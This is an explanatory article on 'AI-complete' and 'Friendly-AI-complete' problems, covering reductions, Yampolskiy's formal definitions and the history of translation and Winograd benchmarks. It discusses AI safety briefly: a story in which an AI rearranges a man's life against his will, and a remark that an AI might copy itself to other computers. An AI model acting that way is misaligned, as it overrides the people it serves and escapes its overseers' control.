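# AI-complete and Friendly-AI-complete problems: whether the classes are meaningful and what equivalence would imply

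## What "complete" means and where the two terms came from

"AI-complete" and "Friendly-AI-complete" (usually shortened to "FAI-complete") are informal labels for very hard problems in artificial intelligence. Researchers call a problem AI-complete when they believe solving it would amount to creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Writers on AI safety call a problem FAI-complete when they believe solving it would amount to creating Friendly AI, a powerful AI whose effects are good for humanity. The word "complete" comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a computer needs for different kinds of problem.

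The labels matter to AI safety because people use them to argue that no part of making an AI safe is easier than the whole. The task seems to involve several separate problems, such as teaching an AI human values, getting it to understand what its operators mean, and getting it to accept being switched off. If each of these is FAI-complete, nobody can make progress by picking the easiest one. That inference is sound in complexity theory because mathematicians have proved the links between the problems, but for AI it is sound only if there is some other good reason to believe the problems are linked.

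### Reduction, hardness and completeness

The best-known complete problems belong to a class called NP. It contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, although finding one may take far longer. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

One problem in NP is satisfiability. An instance is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values meets every condition at once. Here is a small instance with two variables, x and y:

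- x or y
- not-x or y
- x or not-y

Another problem in NP is independent set. An instance is a drawing of points with lines between some of them, together with a number k, and the question is whether one can pick k points with no line between any two of them. Any instance of satisfiability can be turned into an instance of independent set, even though the two problems look unrelated. We draw one point for every term in every condition, which gives six points here. We then draw a line between any two points that come from the same condition or whose terms contradict each other, such as x and not-x. Finally, we set k to the number of conditions, which is three here.

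Because of the lines inside each condition, anyone who picks three points must take exactly one from each, and that point stands for the term that makes the condition true. The lines between contradictory points rule out treating x as both true and false. Picking not-x from the middle condition excludes both copies of x, which leaves y in the top condition and not-y in the bottom one, but those two have a line between them. So the middle pick has to be y. This excludes not-y, so the bottom pick must be x, and either point from the top condition completes the set. These picks make x and y both true, which meets all three conditions. If we add a fourth condition, "not-x or not-y", and set k to four, the new not-x has a line to the bottom x and the new not-y has a line to the middle y, both of which must still be picked. No four points work, and likewise no values of x and y meet all four conditions.

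A recipe of this kind is called a reduction. It turns any instance of problem A into instances of problem B, so that a solver for B also solves A. Conditions with only two terms are an easy special case of satisfiability, but the same recipe works for longer conditions, for which nobody knows a fast method. The drawing takes little work even when the list is long, so a fast solver for independent set would also give a fast solver for satisfiability. This reduction shows that independent set is at least as hard as satisfiability, but does not by itself show the reverse.

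A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. In 1971 Stephen Cook gave a single proof that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. Reductions can be chained, so the reduction above shows that every problem in NP also reduces to independent set. In 1972 Richard Karp used such chains to prove 21 problems NP-complete.

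A completeness proof therefore has two parts. Membership in the class limits how hard the problem can be, and reductions from every other member show that it is at least as hard as any of them. The halting problem, deciding whether a given program will ever stop, meets only the second condition. Every problem in NP reduces to it, so it is NP-hard, but no computer can solve it in general, so it lies outside NP. A fast algorithm for every problem in NP would still leave it unsolved. Because NP-complete problems meet both conditions, a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Whether such an algorithm exists is the open question known as P versus NP.

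Completeness presupposes a class with a definite boundary and an agreed kind of reduction. Even then, a class may have no complete problems, and Michael Sipser constructed such a class in 1982.

### From NP-complete to AI-complete

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo is generally credited with coining "AI-complete" in the 1980s, by analogy with "NP-complete". The evidence is a little weak. It relies on a 1988 paper by John Mallery about the use of AI in foreign policy, and Yampolskiy repeats the attribution in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), relying on an encyclopedia.

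Erik Mueller used the term "AI-complete" in his 1987 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, on computer models of daydreaming. He wrote that daydreaming was one more AI-complete problem, and that if researchers could solve any one problem in artificial intelligence, "we could solve all the others". This goes further than the analogy with NP-completeness allows. Complexity theorists hold only that some problems in NP are NP-complete, whereas Mueller's remark implies that all AI problems are equivalent. Taken literally, it includes chess, and Yampolskiy points out that chess programs already beat all human players. Those programs did not lead to general intelligence. The remark is more plausible as a claim about a particular group of AI problems, but then someone has to say which problems are in the group and why.

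The term reached a wider audience through the Jargon File, a lexicon of hacker slang that Eric Raymond edited. Its 1991 edition defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes" a solution to the strong AI problem (the synthesis of human-level intelligence) and which is "in other words, just too hard". Its two examples are building a system that sees as well as a human and building one that understands and speaks a natural language as well as a human. Either may look like a self-contained module, but every attempt up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the task seemed to require. The entry in a later edition, *AI-complete*, differs mainly in giving the date as 2003 instead of 1991.

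One half of the equivalence in that definition is true by definition, because a machine with human-level intelligence could learn to see and speak as well as a human does. The only support for the other half, that nobody could build human-level vision without first having human-level intelligence, is a record of failures. That record is reasonable evidence that a problem is difficult, but it is a different kind of evidence from a reduction. The procedure for turning satisfiability into independent set works however anyone solves independent set, including by methods nobody has invented yet, whereas a record of failures covers only the methods people have tried. A new method that produced good vision without general intelligence would show that the label was wrong.

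People who used the term knew that it was loose. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, defines a problem as "AI-complete or AI-hard" if solving it is equivalent to creating AGI, and adds that the term mostly conveys difficulty qualitatively. That definition merges "hard" with "complete", but in complexity theory a complete problem must be hard for a class and also belong to it. The difference came up on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote there that the notion was worthwhile even though nobody had proved anything to be AI-complete (McCarthy 2007, *AI-completeness*). His suggested candidate was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation, which no computer program can do for all sentences. Shipman (2007), in a reply under the same title,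 answered that the candidate looked AI-hard, but would be AI-complete only if human minds could do something that no computer can. Otherwise the task is beyond human intelligence too, and it falls outside the class just as the halting problem falls outside NP. Several researchers have since tried to define the class formally.

### Friendly AI and FAI-complete

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI whose effects are good for humanity. Yudkowsky writes about AI risk and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the early book-length treatment of the idea, devotes long sections to the design of an AI's goal system. A Friendly AI would do good because it aims at the right things, not merely because it is restrained. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) discusses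 a version in which programmers would make the goal system "want what we want" before the AI improves itself beyond human control. Muehlhauser and Helm add that this is difficult because human values are complex and hard to specify. The name is used broadly for any powerful AI that turns out well for people, and narrowly for an AI that holds the whole of human values and can be trusted to act on them without supervision. Which problems count as FAI-complete depends a good deal on which meaning a writer intends.

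"FAI-complete" copies the older term with the target changed. According to LessWrong's *Fai-Complete*, a wiki entry last updated in January 2013, the label fits any problem whose solution would amount to having built a Friendly AI. The entry takes its leading argument from "Dreams of Friendliness", an essay that Yudkowsky published in 2008: an AI that only answers questions could be asked "What should I do?", and if it can answer that correctly, its builders have already done the work of making a Friendly AI. The entry attributes a much broader claim to MIRI, that any safe design for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) is FAI-complete. It lists three proposals that the claim would cover:

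- an Oracle AI, which takes no action besides answering questions
- a Tool AI, which works like a calculator and makes no independent decisions
- a Nanny AI, with limited superintelligence and the single task of preventing more advanced AIs until safer ones exist

The entry's editing history shows some uncertainty about how strong the claim was. An early version of *Fai-Complete*, a page Alex_Altair created, reported that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had "noticed" that a Nanny AI is FAI-complete, and stated that building one "would" require solving all the problems of Friendly AI. In the later wording, they "argued" this, and building one "could" require solving those problems. The later wording presents a conjecture rather than a result, and "could" is too weak to establish an equivalence. Editors also removed an earlier sentence that called Friendliness theory "one proposal among many"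 for safe AGI. Removing it made sense if every other safe design needs a Friendly AI inside it, but that was the point in dispute.

The move from AI-complete to FAI-complete also shifted the label from tasks to designs for machines, such as an Oracle AI or a Nanny AI. Vision and language are tasks with inputs and outputs, so one can at least imagine feeding instances of one task to a solver for another. Reducing Friendly AI to a safe Oracle AI would instead require a procedure for getting from the finished oracle to a finished Friendly AI, and asking the oracle what to do is one candidate. The fact that a Tool AI would face many complicated choices, any of which might go badly, is a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't provide such a procedure.

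### The argument from equivalence

The claims that people attach to these labels appear together in a LessWrong discussion that began with a post, *How likely the AI that knows it's evil?*, about a short story by Yudkowsky. In the story, an AI rearranges a man's life against his will to make him happier. It knows exactly how people would have wished to program it but does not care, because nobody programmed it to care. The post calls this possible but unlikely, arguing that an AI that could grasp a wish for human happiness and a list of 107 precautions could surely also have grasped an instruction to reprogram itself as people would want. It then suggests a simpler route to safety, in which programmers make an AI sincere about following the spirit of its commands, provided that it understands what this means. Among humans, a sincere wish to follow a command, plus ordinary skill at understanding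 other people, is usually enough to follow it without doing harm. The post leaves open whether human-level understanding would be enough in an agent with superhuman powers.

One commenter replied that following the spirit of commands was only a trivial variation on "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". The wish comes from Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which sorts imaginary genies partly by whether anyone could safely say this to them. The commenter then drew a general lesson, which contains three claims:

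- **Equal difficulty:** the various problems of making AI safe are all about as hard as one another.
- **Equivalence:** a solution to one of them seems to imply a solution to all of them.
- **The risk corollary:** something that is nearly a solution to any of them carries all the risks of any AI.

The commenter added that this is where terms like "AI-complete" and "FAI-complete" come from. That account is right about equivalence, which is close to what Mueller wrote in 1987, and roughly right about difficulty. The corollary about risk does not share this origin. The Jargon File entry is about problems being too hard and doesn't mention danger. The FAI-complete entry warns of catastrophic choices but makes no general claim about designs that come close to success. Another reply in the thread objected that it all depends on what one means by FAI.

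Two problems can be equally hard without being equivalent. Two combination locks with the same number of digits are equally hard to open by trial and error, but opening one doesn't help with opening the other. In a stricter example from mathematics, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently showed in the 1950s that there are pairs of problems, both beyond any computer, such that a perfect solver for either one would not be enough to solve the other. Equivalence does imply roughly equal difficulty, because if two problems reduce to each other efficiently, neither can be much harder than the other. Complexity theorists therefore infer similar difficulty from reductions, whereas the comment seems to infer equivalence from similar difficulty. Testing the equivalence claim for AI means looking for the reductions. An obvious one to try, from the commenter's own example, is to command an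 AI that follows the spirit of commands to do what the speaker should wish for. This works only if understanding a command includes knowing things about the speaker's good that the speaker has never worked out.

Equivalence does not imply the risk corollary either, and the six-point drawing from earlier shows why. The vertex cover problem asks for the smallest set of points that touches every line. Solving it exactly is equivalent to solving independent set, because the points left over from any largest set with no lines between them form a smallest cover. In the drawing, three points make up the independent set and the other three make up the cover. A simple method always finds a cover at most twice the smallest size. It chooses any line, adds both end points to the cover, crosses out every line they touch, and repeats until no lines remain. On the six-point drawing, this method can end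 up choosing all six points, which is within its guarantee but leaves no points for an independent set. In general, no fast method can guarantee an independent set within any fixed fraction of the best one unless P equals NP. So even when two problems are proved equivalent for exact solutions, a good approximate solution to one may not help approximate the other.

The risk corollary also makes a claim about harm, which reductions do not measure, so it needs two further premises. The first is that a near-solution to any alignment subproblem must already contain an AI capable enough to be dangerous. A program that correctly predicts people's moral judgements nine times in ten, but controls nothing, would be a counterexample if it counts as a near-solution. The second is that a capable AI with almost the right goals is no safer than one whose goals are badly wrong. Neither premise depends on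 whether alignment subproblems reduce to one another.

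## Attempts to define AI-complete problems formally

A formal definition of "AI-complete" needs a precisely defined class of problems, and the natural candidate is the problems that people can solve. Nobody has described that class mathematically, so most proposals treat a person as a black box. They specify when a program may ask a human a question and how much work each answer counts as, but not how the human arrives at the answer.

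In his doctoral thesis, Alan Turing gave his idealised computer, the Turing machine, access to an outside source of answers, which computer scientists now call an oracle. (This is different from the Oracle AI described earlier.) *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) gives the standard example. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can solve that problem by passing each program to the oracle, but it still cannot solve the halting problem for machines that have the same oracle. The proposals below use a person as the oracle.

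### Dividing the work between human and computer

One early proposal came from computer security in 2003, when Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined hard AI problems in order to design CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated users. Their definition, which Yampolskiy quotes, treats an AI problem as a set of questions that some fraction of people can answer with more than a given success rate. The problem is hard if no current program reaches the required rate within a time limit and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. Yampolskiy observes that this makes hardness a matter of democratic consensus. The definition may be good enough for a website, which only needs puzzles that current programs fail, but it does not link one problem to another.

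Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed a more general model, the human-assisted Turing machine. This is an ordinary program that can hand some questions to a person. Its cost has two parts, the person's work and the computer's work. In the simplest version, the human answers correctly in a fixed amount of time. Other versions give the human a response time that depends on the length of the question, a probability of being right, or a reward that improves performance. A 2009 summary of the theory, *AI-complete*, includes these costs:

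| Task | Human's part | Computer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Reading printed text | O(1) | poly(n) |
| Turing test, human remembers the conversation | O(n) | O(n) |
| Turing test, computer must resend the conversation each time | O(n) | O(n²) |
| The same, counting the time the human spends reading | O(n²) | O(n²) |
| Classifying images, human makes every judgement | O(n) | O(n) |
| Classifying images, with less reliance on the human | O(log n) | O(n log n) |

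Here n is the size of the task, such as the number of sentences in a conversation. O(1) means the work required stays below a fixed limit however large n gets, and O(n) means it grows at most in proportion to n. O(log n) means it grows by only a fixed amount each time n doubles, and poly(n) stands for any fixed power of n.

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a machine. A human-assisted machine passes by forwarding every message to its human. If the human remembers the conversation, the machine sends ten sentences for a ten-sentence conversation. If the human forgets everything after each reply, the machine has to resend the earlier sentences with each new one, so it sends one sentence, then two, then three, for a total of 55 after ten turns. This total grows with the square of the conversation's length.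 The human still gives only ten replies but has to read all 55 sentences, so the human's work also grows with the square of the length if reading time is counted.

These pairs measure how much human work a task still needs, and Shahaf and Amir hoped they would make progress in AI measurable on a common scale. The pairs do not show which problems are complete. The Turing test and image classification can have the same pair, but that provides no way of turning a conversation into images to classify. Shahaf and Amir used reductions to connect problems. For example, text-to-speech software turns any written sentence into a spoken one, so a system that fully understood speech could also handle written language.

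### The Human Oracle and the Turing test

Yampolskiy used the same kind of model to define a class. He imagines a function called the Human Oracle, which takes a string of text or data as input and returns another string. One version, HumanBest, can do whatever any human being can do. Another, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds. An "AI problem" is any problem that the Human Oracle can solve. Yampolskiy then gives three definitions, in which "polynomial time" is the technical name for the sense of "quickly" used earlier for NP:

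- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into it.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time, whether or not the Human Oracle can solve it.
- A problem is AI-easy if an ordinary computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

The term "AI-easy" is misleading because it covers even AI-complete problems. Every AI problem is AI-easy, since an oracle for that problem would solve it at once.

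Yampolskiy's main result is that the Turing test is AI-complete. The proof first shows that the test is an AI problem, because it requires human-like performance, which the Human Oracle produces by definition. It then shows that every AI problem reduces to the Turing test. The Human Oracle receives an instance of a problem as a string and returns a solution as a string. A judge could use the first string as a question in a Turing test and the second as the expected answer. This conversion only requires copying strings, which takes very little time.

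The second part of the proof has a gap, because a machine can pass the Turing test without giving correct answers. Turing pointed out that a machine would give itself away by doing arithmetic too accurately, and would therefore make deliberate mistakes, so anyone who used it to do sums would get some wrong. The gap is worse with HumanBest, since a partner with expert answers in every field would not seem like any actual person. To repair the proof, one has to define passing as giving the Human Oracle's answer. The reduction then works, but only because the test now consists of every AI problem phrased as a question.

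Complexity theorists have a similar problem, which is to decide whether a program that checks proposed solutions would accept any of them within a given time limit. This problem is NP-complete almost by definition. Cook's theorem was a discovery because it showed that satisfiability, which does not mention programs, is NP-complete too. A comparable result for AI would link every human ability to one narrow task.

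Yampolskiy's further reductions are only to problems that already accept questions on any subject. He reduces the Turing test to question answering by rephrasing whatever the judge says as a question, and question answering to speech understanding by using text-to-speech software. A reduction to vision would be more surprising. One can turn any question into an image by photographing the text, but a vision system might only transcribe the question without answering it. An encyclopedia entry that Yampolskiy quotes calls vision AI-complete "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough", but a broad enough reading makes general intelligence part of the task's definition. He lists vision only as a strong candidate. Yampolskiy (2013) claims more modestly that "certain" problems are AI-complete or AI-hard, where the 2012 abstract says "numerous" problems are.

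### First-order validity as a candidate

McCarthy's 2007 candidate, deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, is at least precise. He argued that anyone who could decide validity, and also find an example whenever a sentence claims that something exists, could solve any problem that can be stated in first-order logic, including all problems that use set theory.

McCarthy's candidate is complete, but for a class unrelated to human ability. A sentence is valid if and only if it has a proof, so a computer that lists all possible proofs will eventually find one for any valid sentence. If the sentence is not valid, the search may never end. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that provability problems of this kind are complete for the class in which such a search confirms every "yes", and that harder problems lie above that class. One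 of these is deciding whether a program halts on every possible input.

A more realistic version of the problem limits the length of the proof. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how fast a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always settle this by trying every string of up to n symbols, but that takes far too long. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that asking for a polynomial-time method turns Gödel's question into P versus NP. Gödel saw that a fast enough method would let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

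A fast theorem prover probably could not translate a poem unless somebody first stated in logic what makes a translation good. A program that could produce such statements for any task would already need much of the ability that the theorem prover was supposed to supply.

### An AI-hard problem in AI safety

Yampolskiy's definitions also have a direct use in AI safety. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose making a general AI safer by limiting it to roughly human ability. This requires telling the AI what the human limits are, and they argue that specifying these limits comprehensively is AI-hard.

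The argument starts from the claim that the Turing test is AI-complete. A comprehensive specification of human limits would include which questions a person can answer in a given time and which answers people are likely to give. An AI with this specification could look up the likely human replies to each of the judge's messages and send one. It would pass the test, so the Turing test reduces to specifying human limits.

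This reduction works only if the specification contains people's likely answers as well as their limits. A list of limits might include the fact that most people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads within ten seconds. That would help an AI avoid one suspicious reply, but not discuss a childhood holiday. A specification that contains the likely answers is already a complete model of how people converse, so its passing the test would be no surprise.

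The result also covers only a comprehensive specification. Builders can keep an AI below human level without knowing exactly where that level is, because a limit that is too strict also works. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend rough limits, such as capping the number of operations per second and allowing no more than 10 gigabytes of storage, a little less than the compressed text of English Wikipedia. They concede that an AI with limited hardware might still think better than any human. This is a good reason to doubt that the limits would be enough, but it is unrelated to the AI-hardness result.

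### Which human answers?

All of these results depend on the Human Oracle being a well-defined function, and it may not be. The definition of HumanBest does not specify which answer the oracle returns when two experts disagree. HumanAverage makes sense for votes and numbers, but two essays have no obvious average. Yampolskiy suggests combining answers as in the "wisdom of crowds", but different ways of combining them would give different classes of problems.

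The class of human-solvable problems also depends on how long people have and how many work together. Timothy Chow, a mathematician who took part in the mailing-list discussion with McCarthy, pointed out that people play Go or translate a text over hours, but write great novels and do first-rate mathematics over years. He thought people would do best at tasks like McCarthy's if they could work for years as a large community.

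Human reliability raises a similar difficulty. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models human judgement as an oracle that gives a random yes-or-no answer to each query, with independent answers even when a query is repeated. Under that assumption, if a person is right 70% of the time, the majority of three answers is right about 78% of the time, and more repetitions raise the figure further. But a real person asked the same question three times will probably make the same mistake each time. Whether people can "solve" a problem reliably may therefore depend on whether their errors are assumed to be independent.

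The class of AI-complete problems can also change as people learn, whereas satisfiability is in NP regardless of what anyone has built. Yampolskiy's example of an AI-hard problem is Programming, which means turning a description in ordinary language into a working program. He argues that Programming is not AI-complete because some of its instances, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test", are not known to be within human ability. If engineers write such a program, that instance will no longer keep Programming out of the class.

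### Reductions that do all the work

Even if we fixed the class, we would still have to choose a kind of reduction, and polynomial-time reductions may be too powerful. Suppose we reduce the problem "is this number even?" to "is this word 'cat'?". Given a number, we check whether it is even, and output "cat" if it is and "dog" if it isn't. A solver for the second problem will then answer the first correctly, but only because we already worked out the answer ourselves. Aaronson discusses cases like this, in which the "reduction" does all the computation. The same trick makes every problem in P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) complete for P under polynomial-time reductions, except trivial problems whose answer is always "yes" or always "no".

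Complexity theorists avoid this by using weaker reductions for easier classes. For P, *Logics for complexity classes* (2013) allows only reductions whose working memory grows with the logarithm of the input length. As far as anyone knows, that is too little memory to solve every problem in P, so the reduction cannot simply compute the answer.

Yampolskiy's definition has no such safeguard and may need one. If a computer can simulate a brain, it can do whatever a person does in a given time with a limited number of operations. Trazzi and Yampolskiy report an upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ for a five-minute conversation, which is a large but fixed number. If all human abilities are in P for this kind of reason, an algorithm that converts one AI problem into another could solve the first problem itself, then output an instance of the second with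 the same answer. Every AI problem with both "yes" and "no" instances would then be AI-complete.

Yampolskiy says that chess is not AI-complete because a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information. Chess has finitely many positions, so in principle a table could list the right move in each one, and a chess oracle would add nothing to the power of an ordinary polynomial-time program. If some AI problem lies outside P, it therefore cannot reduce to chess, and Yampolskiy is right. But if all AI problems are in P, the reduction algorithm can answer a yes-or-no question itself, then choose a position with a mate in one for "yes" or without one for "no". Chess would then be AI-complete under his definition. His paper allows for the possibility that all AI problems are AI-complete, but if they are AI-complete for this reason, the label no longer distinguishes vision from chess.

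The converting algorithm could now plausibly supply the intelligence itself. *AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing* (Wang, 2024) proposes machines that use language models and other AI models as the oracle. These models are ordinary programs, and Yampolskiy's definition doesn't exclude them from the converting algorithm. The definition needs a kind of reduction that clearly requires no intelligence, as seems true of text-to-speech conversion. Completeness for P is usually defined by limiting the memory a reduction can use, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much intelligence a program contains.

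One way around the difficulty is to give up reductions. Chow had proposed that a problem is AI-complete if the methods used to produce a solver for it could also produce a solver for any problem requiring intelligence. This fits how people usually use the term. Chow noted that it differs from the usual notion of reduction, because the first solver need not help solve the second problem. By this test, tic-tac-toe is clearly not AI-complete. However, the definition depends more on the method than on the problem. If one team solved a problem with a method that works only for that problem, and another solved it with a method that works for everything, it would be unclear whether the problem was AI-complete. Mitch Harris, another participant, felt that solving an AI-complete problem with a very large neural network would be "cheating", which suggests that he too was judging the method.

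### Whether the class has complete problems at all

Sipser showed in 1982 that a variant of BPP, in which programs have access to a specially constructed oracle, has no complete problems. BPP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time using random choices, with a probability of at least two thirds of giving the right answer on every input. Nobody knows whether ordinary BPP has complete problems.

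The difficulty of finding a complete problem for BPP also arises for the class of AI problems. The obvious candidate for a BPP-complete problem is "does this random program accept this input with a probability of at least two thirds?" But if the probability is very close to two thirds, no quick series of trials can settle the question. Excluding such programs would require recognising which programs are reliable on every input, and no algorithm can do that in general. The task "answer any question that people can reliably answer" has the same weakness. It is an AI problem only if the Human Oracle can solve every instance, but nobody knows how to separate the questions that people can reliably answer from the rest. Yampolskiy treats the Turing test's membership in the class as trivial, but membership is the step that fails for the obvious candidate in BPP. The class of AI problems may still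 have a complete member, but someone would have to prove that it does.

### Why a proof needs a description of human behaviour

A proof about human abilities is open to dispute if it lacks a mathematical description of them. For example, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that they had proved a different result.

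Van Rooij and colleagues define a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples of situations paired with behaviours. It must produce a program, within a given length limit, that chooses suitable behaviour at least slightly more often than random guessing would. Because this standard is low, a proof that meeting it is intractable would be striking.

The proof is a reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that earlier work had shown to be intractable. The data in this problem are inputs with yes-or-no labels, and it is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which. Someone with a fast learner for AI-by-Learning could give it the data and check whether the program it produces beats chance. The labels are predictable only if it does, so a fast learner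 would solve Perfect-vs-Chance despite its known intractability.

Guerzhoy objects that the proof and the informal argument use different data. The examples in the informal argument record how humans behave, but the proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources designed to be unlearnable, such as the outputs of a cryptographic scrambling function. A learner could do very well on human behaviour and fail on those sources. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns every pattern of this kind, which computer scientists already knew.

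To test the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in it with the task of classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. The same mathematics would show that learning this task is intractable too, even though neural networks had learned it by 2012. The proof would also apply to telling bright images from dark ones. The mistake resembles saying that a particular list of conditions is hard to satisfy because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the list might contain only two-term conditions and be easy.

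One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because human working memory is small and people mostly follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper. Learning may become much easier if the data includes what they write down. Without those notes, it may become impossible for uninteresting reasons, as when someone encrypts messages with a secret key that the learner never sees. Guerzhoy argues that no reduction to the problem of learning human behaviour can be proved mathematically until someone defines the distribution of that behaviour. He does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable.

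Defining human-level performance may be no easier. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers an extended Turing test with expert judges as a possible definition of human-level language, but expects that some sceptics would reject it. He also thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anyone proves that it is human-level.

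### What a definition of FAI-complete would need

Defining "FAI-complete" formally would raise all of these difficulties and some new ones. "Build a Friendly AI" is a single design task, and a problem with only one instance is trivial in the formal sense, because some program prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program. The definition would therefore have to replace the design task with a family of questions. One possibility is to give the AI a description of a situation and the people in it, and ask for an action that is good for them.

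A formal definition of Friendly-AI-complete (FAI-complete) problems would then need a standard for correct answers. The Human Oracle offers one for AI-complete problems, but it would not be enough for Friendly AI in the narrow sense, or full-coverage Friendly AI, because people disagree about values and such an AI would face choices that nobody has considered. Under the broader meaning, the standard would be about outcomes, and a different set of problems might count as FAI-complete.

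The reductions would have to be too weak to solve the problem on their own. Suppose someone claims to turn a system that understands commands into a Friendly AI by adding a program that chooses the right commands. If that program needs a full grasp of human values, it solves the problem itself, and we learn nothing from the reduction about how hard it is to understand commands.

Finally, complexity theory models a solver as an oracle, which gives answers and has no other effect on the world. Two real AI systems could give the same answers to every question while one of them also copied itself to other computers. A definition of Friendly-AI-complete would have to cover a system's behaviour as well as its answers, and its reductions would have to show that a system built from a safe solver is also safe.

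## What happened to the tasks once called AI-complete

Mueller remarked that solving one AI problem would solve all the others. Nobody has proved that the tasks called AI-complete reduce to one another, but we can still treat the remark as a prediction. If it is right, a machine that translates as well as a person should make it easy to build one that sees or converses as well as a person. We can now check this because machines have matched people on well-known tests of all three abilities.

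Shapiro's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, which Yampolskiy quotes on vision, gives some reasons to expect the prediction to hold. Shapiro calls whole areas of research AI-complete, including natural language, learning, vision and robotics, and holds that solving any of them is "equivalent to solving the entire AI problem". For language, he argues that people can write down virtually all human knowledge, and that understanding what they write takes encyclopedic knowledge. A complete language system would therefore be a complete intelligent system.

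### Machine translation

The argument that translation needs general intelligence is older than the term "AI-complete". Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that computers could not produce high-quality translations on their own. His best-known example is the sentence "The box is in the pen". A reader knows that a box does not fit inside a writing pen and infers that the pen is an enclosure, but Bar-Hillel saw no way for a computer to do the same.

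Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word. *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Ide and Véronis, 1998) reports that others had described the task as AI-complete because it seemed to require common sense and encyclopedic knowledge. The LessWrong wiki page *AI-complete* gives much the same reason for calling translation AI-complete.

There was early evidence that most ambiguous words need much less than this. Ide and Véronis describe a 1950 experiment in which seven translators did about as well with two words on either side of an ambiguous word as with the whole sentence. In 1965, Madhu and Lytle calculated how often each meaning occurs in texts on a given subject, and their program chose the right meaning about 90% of the time. Bar-Hillel's sentence might well be among the other 10%. Hard cases like his may show that perfect translation requires common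 sense, but human translators are not perfect either, so a machine could match them overall and still get his sentence wrong.

Claims of human-level translation began in 2016, when Google announced that it had almost reached this level on its own test sets. According to Machine Translation Weekly (2020), a researcher's blog, public competitions did not really confirm the result. In March 2018, Microsoft claimed in *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018) that its system translated from Chinese to English as accurately as a person. It based the claim on a test in which bilingual evaluators compared the system's translations of a standard set of news stories with human translations.

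DeCamp, in *What Does It Mean for Artificial Intelligence to Achieve Parity*, notes that AI researchers had not expected human-level translation until 2024. But their forecast was for a machine that could translate most types of text in most popular languages, though only about as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation. Microsoft compared its system with professional translators, but only on one type of text and one pair of languages.

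Microsoft's system could translate but do nothing else. If matching professionals on news stories counts as solving translation, the prediction failed in 2018. If it does not, because poems, contracts and other languages remained, then translation was still unsolved and the result is little evidence for or against the prediction.

### Pronouns and common sense

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to require the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind. One of its questions uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and asks what is too large. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after an example by Terry Winograd. People usually called language understanding as a whole AI-complete, rather than pronoun resolution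 in particular. But Levesque offered his test as a better alternative to the Turing test, so passing it was supposed to show real understanding.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the test's design was meant to prevent cheating. The test uses only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A crude rule such as "pick the noun mentioned last" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. The rules also exclude pairs that word association can solve. For example, a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast" is too easy, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

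People score around 95% on Winograd schemas. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs solved 58% of 60 similar pronoun problems. The first program to beat chance on the schemas themselves scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team's reached 90.1% that November. Both teams took a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text and trained it further on pronoun problems.

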